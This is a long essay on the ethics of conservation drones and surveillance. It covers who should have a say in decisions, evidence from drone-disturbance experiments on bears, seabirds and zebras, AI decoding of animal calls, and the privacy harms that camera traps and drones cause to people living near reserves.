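The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle is circular. Suppose a park must choose between two drone routes. The ridge route would disturb only herders, and the valley route only honey gatherers. If only those whom the decision actually affects have a right to take part, the park must choose a route before it can know whom to ask. If it picks the ridge, the gatherers had no right to take part, although they had just as much at stake as the herders.

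Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. That group grows quickly, because money spent on a drone could have paid for a clinic, or for a park on another continent. He accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this might be wildly impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

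Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. Theorists wanted to use the principle to set the boundary of a decision-making group, but on this reading there should ideally be no boundary. The principle doesn't identify the next best arrangement either. If the whole world cannot vote on a patrol route, it does not follow that the nation should decide instead of the village.

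Lagerspetz also objects to including too many people. Goodin considered this harmless, because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote on prejudice, or on how they would like others to live. For example, a million donors who love elephants would not vote at random on patrols around a village of a thousand people, and they would outvote the villagers.

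A route planner makes the circularity easier to handle, because the park can list candidate routes before anyone chooses one. It can note who lives, works or breeds along each route, then consult all the people and estimate the animals' interests. This is Goodin's solution restricted to the options under consideration. It leaves out the people who would have used the clinic, but the time to ask them is when somebody sets the budget. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms somebody's important interests and that person has no influence over it, there is reason to investigate, even if the right remedy comes from some other theory. By this test, the case of the woodcutters in cell A warrants investigation.

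The principle is hard to apply to future people. A park can appoint somebody to argue for them, and Lagerspetz agrees that this might improve the decision. But he denies that it counts as participation, because representatives take part on behalf of others only if those people can authorise them. Tännsjö goes further in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, arguing that we cannot affect people several generations from now, so leaving them out does not breach the principle. Even if he is right that the principle gives them no vote, a park can include the survival of a species in its objective.

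### The case for including animals

Lagerspetz restricts the principle to "competent adults", which he says is simply a way to set aside disputes about children, animals and future generations. The political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka take up the dispute about animals in *Political Animals*, which summarises their book *Animals and the Right to Politics*. The book argues that many animals already practise politics by making group decisions, sharing out leadership and settling conflicts. In one of their examples, tuberculosis killed the dominant males in a troop of olive baboons. The survivors adopted a more tolerant way of living, which newly arrived young males learned, and it outlasted all the original survivors.

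Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that wild animals have a right to govern themselves, and that people should withdraw their territorial claims from many of the remote areas where these animals live and deal with them through a kind of diplomacy. Non-interference would be the default, so people would have to justify sending in a survey drone. It is less clear how the model applies to an anti-poaching patrol, which intrudes on the animals in order to protect them. Critics raised a related problem about their earlier work. *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (Donaldson and Kymlicka, 2013) responds to Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta on several issues, including whether people should intervene to reduce suffering in nature.

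Bauböck, in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, accepts that animals are social and political beings and potentially our moral equals, but denies that they can be our political equals. States are equals in international law partly because they write it together. A treaty protecting a herd's territory would still be an agreement among states, monitored by human institutions, and the herd would have no part in writing it. He seems right. The baboons' ability to run their own troop is a good reason to give their interests weight, but it does not let them accept or reject a flight plan, so somebody still has to estimate what they would want.

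### Choice tests and the price an animal will pay

Researchers can improve that estimate with tests in which an animal's behaviour shows what it wants. In a choice test, they offer two options and record which one the animal takes. This ranks the options but does not show how much the difference matters, since an animal may choose one bed over another while caring little about either. To measure strength of preference, researchers make the animal work for one option and increase the work required until it gives up. The same method can measure how hard an animal will work to escape something.

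*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a well-known series of experiments by Mason and co-workers on mink, a semi-aquatic species farmed in cages for fur. Each mink could push through doors to reach different resources, including food, a nest box, toys, an empty compartment and a pool about 150 by 50 centimetres and at most 20 centimetres deep. None had experienced open water before. The mink explored freely for two days, and then the researchers tested them over five days while adding weight to the doors. The heaviest door an animal will push shows how much it values what is behind it, and the empty compartment shows how much of that effort reflects only a wish for more space. A farmer could not measure these preferences just by watching mink in cages without water.

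A park could try a rough version with a drone. Suppose it puts out two equal piles of feed and hovers a drone over one. If 90 of every 100 visits go to the quiet pile, the herd prefers to avoid the drone. The park then adds feed under the drone until the visits divide evenly. If that takes 3 extra kilograms, then 3 kilograms is the price of the drone to this herd, in this week. (These numbers are invented.)

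The amount of extra feed a herd needs before it accepts the drone would be hard to use in an objective. In a drought, the same herd might accept the drone for 1 extra kilogram because it is hungrier, even if the drone frightens it just as much. The animals that come to the feed may also be the bold ones, while mothers with young stay away. Mink on a farm can practise with the doors for days, but a shy or rare wild species might suffer more from the test than from the survey. An animal in a choice test also responds to what it has experienced or can see, so it cannot weigh a fright today against fewer poachers next year, which is the trade-off the park has to settle in its objective.

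### Machine decoding of animal sounds

Some people expect AI to remove this limit by translating what animals say. Jeremy Coller, whose foundation awards an annual $100,000 prize for research on communicating with animals, said in June 2026 that "we'll crack the code by 2030" and give "a long overdue voice to the voiceless". He conceded in the same announcement, *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (Jeremy Coller Foundation, 2026), that genuine two-way communication remained out of reach. Pilcher also believes meaningful conversation is close, in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (2026).

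Many field researchers are less enthusiastic. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, quotes the dolphin researcher Stephanie King as saying that the focus on speaking dolphin does the animals "a disservice". Luke Rendell, who also studies marine mammals, warned that the hype had outpaced the science.

AI is already good at sorting sounds into categories that people have defined. Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, tested models that answer questions about animal recordings in words. The latest version of NatureLM-audio, a model built for animal sounds, identified call types with 88% accuracy on an older test. On their new, broader test, it correctly judged whether a recording contained an alarm call only 59% of the time and identified the animal's behaviour 34% of the time. After further training on a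 large new dataset, these scores rose to 70% and 87% respectively. Models are improving fast where labelled recordings exist. Plachouras and colleagues still advise having experts check the results, because conservation decisions could otherwise be based on invented species, behaviours or counts.

Knowing whether an animal is content or distressed would help more in setting an objective. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, trained a program to tell pleasant from unpleasant states in the calls of seven hoofed species, including cows, pigs, wild boar and Przewalski's horses. It was right 89.5% of the time, but a program that always answered "unpleasant" would have been right about 81% of the time, because most of the test calls came from unpleasant states. On a fairer measure, which gives both kinds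 of call equal weight, the trained program scored 83.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result is real, but it transfers poorly to a herd under a drone. The researchers used only contact calls and left out situations of intense fear or distress, so that they could separate unpleasantness from agitation. They labelled each call by whether earlier studies of behaviour had classed the situation in which the animal made it as pleasant or unpleasant. The program therefore learned to reproduce human judgements about those situations. Agitation is easier to hear than unpleasantness. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, the link between calls and arousal is fairly consistent across mammals, while the link with good or bad feeling is less clear.

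Working out what a call means is harder still. The usual method is to play a recording and watch what the animals do. Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz (2025), in *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, point out that this can hardly test a call that means "stay put", since an animal that obeys the call looks the same as one that ignores it. Observers could not tie most rook calls to a particular situation, and males in the same group seem to share few calls. Researchers have learned more about dolphin calls, but it has taken decades. According to Pilcher, a team in Florida's Sarasota Bay has logged more than 250 whistles over that time that work roughly as names, and has recently identified 20 other whistles that several dolphins share. The team then played sounds back underwater while drones filmed the response.

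The work that won the 2026 prize comes closest to asking the animals. Julie Elie had sorted the calls of zebra finches into 11 types, with meanings such as hunger or aggression, and wanted to know whether the birds would sort them the same way. She trained them to press a button that played calls, and each day only one type earned seeds. The birds learned to wait when they heard the rewarded type and to cut the others short. Scientific American reports that they made mistakes but always did better than chance. They confused long-distance with short-distance contact calls, which sound very different, but never confused short contact calls with short alarm calls, which sound alike. This pattern of mistakes is strong evidence that they group calls by meaning. The foundation also claims that a call brings up a mental image, but this is less certain, because a bird could also group two calls because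 it hears them in similar circumstances.

Elie's birds were trained to answer a question about their own calls, but consultation would require an answer about a human plan. Better translation might not help with that. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, 2022) showed mathematically, for two simplified models of language, that a machine could in principle learn to translate without matching texts. They suggest that this may work for animals if their communication is complex enough. But even a perfect translation would reveal only what animals tell one another, and nothing in the finch or dolphin research suggests that either species has a call for next season's survey or any way to weigh its benefits.

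Decoding could still improve the estimates. A park could use a reliable alarm-call detector to learn which flights frighten a herd. The legal scholar César Rodríguez-Garavito hopes that decoding will bring animals' perspectives into decisions such as marine-protection rules, but he also warns that people could use the same tools to lure animals. A poacher could play a convincing contact call without knowing what it means.

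## What drone experiments show about stress in wild animals

To include disturbance in a drone's objective, a park first has to measure it. *Disturbance* is a change in an animal's behaviour or physiology caused by an outside event, such as a drone flight. Biologists have flown drones over bears, antelope, zebras and nesting birds and recorded whether the animals looked up, moved away or had a faster heartbeat. The results vary with the species, the flight and which of these responses the researchers recorded.

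### Four wild bears with heart monitors

In 2015 Mark Ditmer, a wildlife biologist at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues published the first test of how a drone affects the physiology of wild animals. They had already fitted black bears in north-western Minnesota with tracking collars and implanted heart monitors for a study of hibernation. They flew a small four-rotor drone about 20 metres above four of these bears, for about five minutes at a time. The four were two mothers with cubs, a one-year-old male and a female who had just entered her winter den, according to Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear*.

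Akpan (2015) reported in *The heart rates of black bears spike when drones fly overhead* that the bears' heart rates rose on every flight and often doubled. In the most extreme case, a mother's rate went from about 41 beats a minute to 162. Rates usually returned to normal within about ten minutes, but one bear took three and a half hours. The bears reacted more strongly in windy weather, perhaps because they could not hear the drone until it was close.

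Press accounts differ slightly on the number of flights. Akpan and Science News give 18, while MPR News' *Minnesota bear research finds drones, wildlife may not fly* (2015) and Holland's *How Drones Are Affecting Wildlife in Surprising Ways* (2015) give 17. Holland's figure is for successful flights, which may explain the difference.

The collars showed a clear change in movement on only two flights. One bear ran faster than at any other time that year, and another travelled seven or eight kilometres into a neighbour's territory. A researcher with only the collar data would have judged all the other flights harmless. But the collars recorded only location, so a bear that stopped eating and stared at the drone would also have looked undisturbed. The bears' visible behaviour may therefore have matched their heart rates more closely than their movements did.

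David Wilkie of the Wildlife Conservation Society objected to calling the drone a "stressor". He told Holland that heart rate is "really an indication of arousal", and that any animal becomes alert at an unfamiliar sound. He also pointed out that the bears' heart rates soon settled and most stayed where they were. Jerod Merkle, a University of Wyoming zoologist who also had no part in the study, saw the rise in heart rate as a sign that the bears were preparing to fight or flee.

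Heart rate, like animal calls, shows agitation more clearly than unpleasant feeling, so it can't settle this alone. But brief curiosity doesn't explain a heart rate that takes hours to fall, or a mother leaving her home range. Wilkie could be right about most of the other flights.

### What each measure can miss

Researchers use four main measures of disturbance.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
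|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score | A grade, from calm grazing to panicked flight | Stress that does not show; a few frightened animals in a calm group |
| Flight initiation distance | How far away the drone is when animals flee | Alarmed animals that stay, such as parents on eggs |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute, from an implant or a nearby sensor | Whether the animal is afraid or only alert |
| Stress hormones | Cortisol or corticosterone in blood or droppings | Which event raised the level |

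Behaviour scores are the easiest to collect, because an observer can record behaviour from a distance with binoculars or a video camera. In grazing animals, an early sign of disturbance is *vigilance*, which means raising the head to scan for danger. In *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 for undisturbed to 5 for fleeing in panic. They gave each group the highest level that more than half its members sustained. During one drone flight, a zebra mother moved her calf away from the drone, but the group scored only 1, the level for brief glances.

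Heart rate can reveal reactions that an observer can't see, but it is hard to record. Ditmer's team had to anaesthetise bears to implant heart monitors, so samples are small. Hormones might help separate stress from alertness, and Wilkie recommended measuring cortisol in droppings. But the cortisol in a dropping reflects hours of an animal's life, so it is hard to link to one five-minute flight. Blood samples can be timed more precisely, but researchers must catch the animal to take them. Geldart, Barnas and colleagues (2022), in *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys*, warn that catching a nesting bird can interrupt incubation, even for its neighbours.

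Few drone studies measure physiology. Geldart and colleagues cited only three earlier ones, two on bears and one on king penguins. Scholten and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that short exposure to drones did not alter stress responses in breeding tree swallows.

### Captive bears that got used to the drone

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response as a stimulus is repeated. In *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*, Ditmer, Werden and colleagues (2019) tested whether bears habituate to drones by flying one over five captive black bears. The bears shared an enclosure of 372 square metres and already had heart monitors implanted under their skin. The researchers flew the drone 15 metres above them, lower than in most surveys, to make sure the bears would react at first.

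The researchers flew drones on two days a week for four weeks in spring, with five five-minute flights each day. They repeated the programme in autumn, after a 118-day break, for a total of 80 flights. For each flight, they compared a bear's highest heart rate with the upper end of its normal range in the half hour before that day's flights. They counted the bears as habituated once the average rise on the first flight of the day was no more than 10 beats a minute and stayed that low.

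As a group, the bears met this standard in the third week, although most individual bears fell below 10 beats only in the fourth. When flights resumed after the break, their reactions were about as weak as at the end of spring. Ditmer and colleagues call this strong evidence of habituation. The spring result is convincing because the response shrank both from week to week and from the first flight to the fifth within a day. The autumn result is a little weaker because there was no comparison group of bears new to the drone, so a seasonal change in how strongly bears react could explain part of it.

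Wild bears may take longer than captive bears to get used to drones. The captive bears lived around visitors, staff and lawnmowers. Their largest heart-rate rises were roughly 40 to 80 beats a minute, compared with 47 to 123 in the wild bears. Wild bears may also encounter drones only occasionally, although Ditmer and colleagues note that anti-poaching flights could be as frequent as those in their experiment.

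They also warn that habituation can be dangerous. Bears may listen for road noise to judge when it is safe to cross, and a bear that has learned to ignore one machine might pay less attention to others. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, an objective that subtracts points for heart-rate spikes or fleeing animals would score the fourth week of flights higher than the first, even if a hunter in a truck could now approach the bears more easily.

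Repeated flights can also cause *sensitisation*, in which the response grows. *Assessing the disturbance potential of small unoccupied aircraft systems* reports that gray seals in Nova Scotia showed no obvious reaction to a small fixed-wing drone, but notes that some seal colonies in the UK have become more sensitive to drones. A designer therefore can't assume a herd will get used to the flights.

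### Eiders on their nests and herds in Namibia

Drones do not always cause hidden stress. Geldart and colleagues recorded the heartbeats of 11 common eiders, a sea duck, as they sat on their nests on an island in Arctic Canada. The researchers replaced one egg in each nest with a plastic egg that held microphones, so they never had to catch a bird. They then carried out a real population survey with a four-rotor drone, which flew back and forth over the colony in straight lines, 30 metres up. During the survey, the eiders' heart rates were not detectably different from two hours earlier, however close the drone was, and no bird left her nest.

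This is better evidence of calm than behaviour alone, but it has gaps. The eiders had already experienced practice flights and other drone projects that season, so they may have habituated before the recordings began. The researchers analysed ten-second clips, and the nearest distance band ran from 0 to 150 metres. A clip from that band could have been recorded with the drone 140 metres away, so a brief rise in heart rate as it passed overhead might not appear. The researchers also discarded unclear recordings, some of which probably came from moving birds with faster heartbeats.

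The flight pattern may matter as much as the species. The Minnesota drone flew to each bear's location and circled, while the eiders' drone passed over without singling out any nest. In the king penguin study that Geldart and colleagues cite, pilots deliberately approached the birds at heights of 2 to 50 metres, and the heart rates of adults and chicks rose. Animals may perceive a drone that heads straight for them as a predator.

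*Ungulate responses and habituation to unmanned aerial vehicles in Africa’s savanna* (vanVuuren, vanVuuren and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of trials on hoofed animals, conducted in a fenced reserve in Namibia where the animals had not encountered drones before. The researchers made 397 passes over 99 flights and analysed 346 of the passes, from 76 flights at heights of 15 to 55 metres. The animals showed no visible response on 47% of these passes, became alert on 33% and moved away on 19%. The researchers recorded only behaviour, so the 47% could include passes where the animals' heart rates rose.

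The animals' reactions clearly depended on both the drone's height and its model. At 35 metres, on a third pass, the loudest model had a predicted 90% chance of at least alerting the animals. The reference model, a Phantom 3, alerted them more often than the quieter Mavic Pro but was about equally likely to make them move. The researchers suggest that animals notice a drone because of its noise and leave because it is close. They estimate that above 50 metres, with a sound level under 50 decibels, the chance of movement on a first pass is below 6% for any of the drones. Of the four models, only the Mavic Pro was that quiet at 50 metres.

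Reactions also varied with the species in the herd. Zebras in mixed herds reacted more strongly than other animals, except when oryx were present. The oryx may have reassured them, but the researchers also suggest the animals' relative fitness as an explanation, and they can't tell from their data which is right.

With each further pass in a flight, the odds of a stronger reaction fell by about a fifth, which vanVuuren and colleagues take as evidence of rapid habituation. The effect was weak at low heights. Part of the decline may come from how they collected the data. They kept making passes until the battery ran low or the animals were out of sight, so a herd that ran away contributed no later passes. The later passes therefore came disproportionately from calmer herds, and would show weaker reactions even if no animal had habituated. The trials also can't show whether tolerance lasted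 until the next day.

### How close a drone can come to birds

Many guidelines for drones near wildlife recommend a minimum height of about 50 metres. Some of the support comes from *A meta-analysis of disturbance caused by drones on nesting birds* (Cantu de Leija, Mirzadi and colleagues, 2023), which combined 17 studies covering 40,135 birds and found no evidence of disturbance when drones flew above 50 metres. At or below that height the results were mixed, and birds that nest alone reacted most strongly. Birds that nest on the ground in colonies showed no evidence of disturbance at any height.

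Cantu de Leija and colleagues counted a bird as disturbed only if it left its nest. They treated a result as strong evidence of *no* disturbance if its whole margin of error lay below 50% of birds leaving (a log-odds of zero), so a result could meet that standard even if some birds left. On average across all heights, about 18% of birds left (a log-odds of −1.54), with a margin of error from 6% to 44%, which they describe as a small effect. Fewer birds left when drones flew above 50 metres, but the finding is only that most birds stayed, and just 9 of the 31 results came from flights that high.

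Two years later, a larger review, *A meta-analysis of the impact of drones on birds* (Brisson-Curadeau, Lacombe and colleagues, 2025), drew on 149 studies and found that a bird's chance of taking flight depended strongly on the drone's distance and speed, the bird's size and whether it was breeding. Mongabay's *Bird watching with drones might want to watch your distance study says* (2024) reports the resulting advice that drones should stay at least 30 metres from large breeding birds such as penguins and pelicans, 50 metres from medium-sized ones such as gulls and herons, and 70 metres from small ones such as terns. Fast fixed-wing drones disturbed birds more than slower rotor drones, probably because predators attack at speed.

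Birds with eggs or chicks were less likely to flee. Meredith Palmer, a conservation scientist at Yale who was not involved in the research, told Mongabay that this doesn't show they are calm. She expected a "huge physiological stress response" in a bird torn between avoiding a threat and protecting its young. If she is right, an objective that counts only fleeing birds would favour flights over occupied nests despite the stress to the parents.

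The most detailed distances come from *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025), which reports 1,492 drone flights towards ten colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea at heights of 5 to 50 metres. The researchers first watched the colonies without drones and found that, on average, up to about 9% of the birds were in the air at any time, so they counted a flight as a disturbance if more than 10% of the colony took off in response. By that standard, 7.4% of flights caused a disturbance. The distances below are straight-line distances from the drone to the nearest edge of the colony.

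| Species | Flights that caused a disturbance | Mean distance (m) | Longest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tern | 16.1% | 68 | 173 |
| Sandwich tern | 16.9% | 78 | 158 |
| Black-headed gull | 5.6% | 26 | 126 |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 12.1% | 25 | 67 |
| Great cormorant | 0.5% | 6 (one event) | 6 |
| Eurasian spoonbill | 0% | none | none |

The abstract gives a fleeing distance of about 5 metres for spoonbills, but no spoonbill colony took off in 277 flights. The percentages for terns are probably too low, because after a disturbance the team stopped flying at lower heights over that colony. The most sensitive birds therefore faced fewer of the most disturbing flights.

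These results make a fixed minimum height look inadequate. The longest distances at which both tern species took off are consistent with a drone flying 50 metres up and at least 150 metres to the side. That drone would have complied with a 50-metre height rule and still made terns take off. Velilla and colleagues recommend staying more than 170 metres from common terns, 160 from Sandwich terns, 110 from black-headed gulls and 50 from the rest, while flying no lower than 50 metres. The longest distance at which black-headed gulls took off was greater than the distance recommended for them, so keeping to it would not have prevented every disturbance in the study's data.

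How sensitive cormorants appear to drones can depend on which reactions researchers count. Velilla and colleagues found great cormorants almost indifferent to drones, but Weimerskirch and colleagues, who tested sub-Antarctic seabirds, had ranked imperial cormorants among the most sensitive. The two species may differ, but Weimerskirch's team also counted birds that became vigilant or looked at the drone, whereas Velilla's team counted only birds that took off.

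One species can also disturb others. In Moreton Bay, Australia, researchers flew a drone towards flocks of shorebirds 240 times. The University of Queensland's *Battle for the skies* (2023) reports that 11 species had less than a 20% chance of taking flight when the drone was above 60 metres. The exception was the critically endangered eastern curlew, which fled even from a drone at 120 metres, the legal ceiling. When the curlews took off, nearby birds of other species did too. A drone flying high enough to avoid disturbing the other species directly could therefore still cause them to flee by disturbing the curlews.

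### One drone and two drones over zebras

Conservation teams increasingly fly several drones at once. Afridi and colleagues tested how a second drone affects plains zebras in Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya, scoring the reactions on their scale from 0 to 5. The mean score was 1.19 with one drone, close to brief glances, and 4.10 with two, which is a coordinated retreat.

| | One drone | Two drones |
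|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8 | 5 |
| Groups of zebras | 2 | 2 |
| Heights (m) | 30, 45, 60 and 75 | Five pairs, from 20 and 30 to 60 and 70 |
| Average length of flight | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Approach | Straight | One straight, one curving in from the side |
| Mean score in the text | 1.19 | 4.10 |

The paper's summary table gives different means, 1.31 and 3.90, and the scores it lists for each flight average 1.25 and 3.90. The discrepancy matters little, since the gap between the two means is more than two and a half points whichever figures are used. It is harder to work out what caused that gap.

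The flights with two drones were also longer, used different heights and brought one drone in on a different path. They took place over different zebras, which may have been more nervous. Afridi and colleagues made several flights over each group with only about two minutes between them, so a herd frightened by one flight could still have been nervous during the next. Some of the animals may also have met other teams' drones in the days before. Any of these factors could have raised the scores even if the second drone had no effect.

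Afridi and colleagues resampled their 13 flights 20,000 times, and the score with two drones was higher every time, so the gap does not depend on one or two unusual flights. But resampling can't remove a difference that affects all the flights with two drones, such as their length. It also can't make the 13 flights independent, because they covered only four groups of zebras.

Noise is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate that either, because the zebras could also see the drones. Two drones measured 5 to 8 decibels louder than one. Two equally loud sources at the same distance would be only about 3 decibels louder than one, and part of the excess may be because the second drone flew 10 metres below the first. The researchers didn't measure what the zebras heard during the trials. They recorded the sound afterwards to avoid upsetting the animals with microphones.

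The role of other species is just as unclear. Afridi and colleagues report stronger reactions where Thomson's gazelles were present, since the gazelles usually reacted first. But gazelles were present on only two flights, which scored 1 and 4, and the highest score came from a group of only zebras.

The paper describes the study as preliminary and advises against directly comparing one and two drones at the same height. The results give a park good reason to be cautious about flying two drones, but they don't provide a number to use in an objective. A better test would fly both one drone and two over the same groups, in random order, at the same height and for the same length of time.

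### Drones compared with the surveys they replace

Whether a drone survey harms animals depends partly on the *baseline*, the situation it is compared with. Almost any flight disturbs animals more than leaving them alone would, but it may disturb them less than a helicopter or a line of people walking through a colony.

Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues note that many studies report less disturbance from drones than from ground counts or helicopters. The older methods have well-known drawbacks. Geldart and colleagues cite studies in which surveys on foot or by crewed aircraft raised the heart rates of penguins, albatrosses and petrels. *Aerial surveys cause large but ephemeral decreases in bear presence* reports that survey flights in Kodiak, Alaska, briefly but sharply reduced the presence of bears at salmon streams. According to Cantu de Leija and colleagues, people on foot can also leave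 trails that lead predators to nests, and flying in crewed aircraft is the leading cause of death at work for wildlife biologists.

Drones can also save labour. Cantu de Leija and colleagues describe a count of common terns that took 12 people four hours on the ground. Two people with a drone took about 90 minutes and found more than 93% as many birds.

Direct comparisons are rarer than these examples suggest. In 2022 Geldart and colleagues knew of only one study that compared birds' responses to several counting methods. It found that lesser black-backed gulls changed their behaviour less for a drone than for people walking through the colony. The study did not measure heart rate, and the evidence from penguins and albatrosses comes from separate studies, so the results cannot be compared directly.

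A survey method can also disturb animals severely even if it disturbs them less than the alternative. The largest effect in Cantu de Leija and colleagues' analysis came from a study of common redshanks, a wading bird, and corresponds to nearly every bird leaving its nest. The study still concluded that drones disturbed redshanks less than traditional surveys did.

Because drone flights are cheap, a park may also survey more often. In a hypothetical case, if a drone survey causes a fifth as much disturbance as a helicopter survey, but the park does ten a year instead of one, total disturbance doubles. Most published comparisons cover a single survey, so a park should compare a year of drone surveys with a year of helicopter surveys. If nobody surveyed an area before the park bought a drone, the right comparison is with no survey at all.

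### What a designer may infer

A designer who wants to put disturbance into an objective must first decide which reactions count as disturbance. In the invented example of a survey drone and a breeding herd, the low route disturbed 200 animals, which could mean that 200 raised their heads or that 200 ran. In the Namibian trials, 19% of passes caused a disturbance if only movement counts, and 53% did if alertness counts as well. The same choice applies to an experimental drone that adjusts its flight to a behaviour score.

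If a herd runs from a drone, the drone has almost certainly disturbed it. If the herd keeps grazing, its members might still be reacting, as the bears were, or they might not be, like the eiders. A designer should therefore record calm behaviour as "no visible response" rather than as zero stress. The designer can say more if heart rates have been measured in the same species under a similar flight, but such measurements exist for very few species.

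The experiments don't establish a single safe height. The safest published distance to use at a site is the one for the most sensitive species likely to be there, because its alarm can spread to other animals. Extra height isn't always enough. A drone at the legal ceiling in Moreton Bay still frightened curlews, so a planner would have to route flights around them. The plan should also account for season, breeding stage, drone model and direction of approach. An estimate from one reserve may be badly wrong in another, especially where animals have learned to fear people or machines.

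The effects of months or years of flights are mostly unknown. Ditmer told Holland that frequent flights could turn brief stress into chronic stress, which might affect reproduction, feeding and resistance to disease. Joshua Wilson, who led the Moreton Bay research, worries that curlews driven repeatedly from their feeding grounds may lack the energy to migrate and breed. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither researcher's experiments tested them. The longest record here, from the captive bears, runs from April to October and covers only their heart rates. To learn whether regular flights reduce the number of young that animals raise, a park could survey some bird colonies by drone over several seasons, leave similar ones alone, and count the chicks that fledge in each.

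## What anti-poaching surveillance does to people who live near wildlife

Unlike animals, people who live beside a reserve can explain how monitoring equipment affects them, and they describe four kinds of harm. They lose privacy when a device records them. They change their behaviour because a device might be recording them. They suffer from *function creep*, when somebody uses a tool or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified installing it. Some also face violence from rangers, soldiers or police who act on information about them.

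Researchers have recorded invasions of privacy in dozens of countries, but accounts of the worst violence come from places where AI played no known part.

### People in wildlife photographs

Camera traps photograph people as well as animals. In *Human Bycatch*, Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018) use the fishing term for species caught by accident to describe people recorded by devices set up to record wildlife. To find out how common this is, they searched the scientific literature for field studies that used camera traps, found 1,324 papers, and sent a questionnaire to 973 of the papers' authors in March 2017. The 235 who responded, about a quarter, described their most recent projects, which took place in 65 countries.

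About 90% of respondents said their cameras had photographed people at least once. Some 92% of the projects did not set out to photograph anybody, but 89% of those did. People appeared in fewer than 1% of the pictures in two-fifths of all the projects, but in at least 10% of the pictures in nearly a quarter. Half the respondents had images of somebody they judged to be breaking the law, for example by trespassing or carrying plants out of a protected area. A third had images of people doing something private, such as performing a ritual or going to the toilet, or hiding their faces from the camera.

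Only 8% of the projects had set out to photograph people, yet 44% of respondents made some use of pictures of suspected lawbreaking in managing the area. This required no changes to the cameras and no new software. A quarter of respondents thought that images of people had improved conservation decisions, often by directing effort towards "hotspots" of illegal activity, which is roughly what PAWS does by calculation. Reuse isn't inevitable, though. A few projects used databases that discard pictures of people, and 27% of respondents had decided in advance how to handle such pictures.

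Three-quarters of respondents said that somebody had interfered with their cameras. Cameras were removed in 65% of projects, and ordinary theft could explain many of those removals. In 23% of projects, somebody covered or blocked a camera and left it there, which theft explains poorly. When asked for reasons, two-thirds of respondents cited fear of what might happen to the pictures. One had met a woman who thought the team was photographing children to steal them later.

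Projects whose teams told residents about the cameras suffered as much interference as the others. Some teams may have started explaining only after they ran into trouble, so this doesn't prove that explaining is useless. How much say residents had may also matter. Of the respondents who had told residents about their project, 37% said they had also involved them in it, for example in setting up the cameras, but only 12% said they had asked permission.

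The survey's main weakness is that it covered camera owners and not the people in the pictures. Respondents could only guess why somebody had damaged a camera, and they were not asked what happened to the people they photographed. Because Sandbrook and colleagues found their respondents through published papers, they also missed many park staff, who are probably more willing to use pictures for enforcement. The 44% may therefore be too low for cameras in general. Researchers rarely write about the privacy of the people they photograph. Of the 1,265 papers Sandbrook and colleagues reviewed, two mentioned it, while 83 mentioned camera theft.

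### Women who fell silent at Corbett

Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, spent 14 months around Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India and interviewed 270 people who live near the reserve's cameras, many of them women. In *The Gendered Forest*, Simlai and colleagues (2024) argue that people can easily use digital conservation tools for other purposes, and that at Corbett the tools extend men's scrutiny of women into the forest.

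Women can legally enter some areas at the forest's edge to gather firewood and grass, according to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024). Domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread in the region, and many women spend long hours in the forest to escape difficult homes. Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* reports that they sing, talk about sex, and sometimes drink and smoke there, away from the men of the village.

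Cameras changed how the women behaved even where nobody misused a picture. The women told Simlai that they talked and sang much more quietly when they saw one, because they didn't know who might be watching or listening. But singing also keeps elephants and tigers away, so a quiet group is more likely to surprise one. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed. Her death shows that the danger is real, though nothing in the University of Cambridge's account of the study links it to a camera.

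Other people did misuse the equipment. A camera trap photographed a woman relieving herself, and somebody shared the picture in local Facebook and WhatsApp groups as deliberate harassment. Forest rangers flew drones over women to scare them away from places where they had a legal right to gather wood. Some women dropped their loads and ran for cover.

These harms call for different remedies. Deleting every picture of a person would have kept the woman's picture off WhatsApp, but the women would still have stopped singing, because they fell silent when they saw the camera, regardless of what it stored. Moving the cameras away from gathering routes might have let them keep singing. Neither step would have stopped the drone flights. A better objective for the drone's software wouldn't have stopped them either, because the pilot meant to frighten the women.

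Simlai's long stay makes his findings credible on matters that women in a conservative society would be unlikely to discuss with a surveyor on a short visit. His interviews can't show how many women became quieter, by how much, or whether animals attacked more often as a result. He also studied only one reserve, Corbett, which the University of Cambridge presents as a worst case. Paneque-Gálvez, an environmental researcher in Mexico who commented on the study, sees it as evidence that surveillance devices burden women disproportionately.

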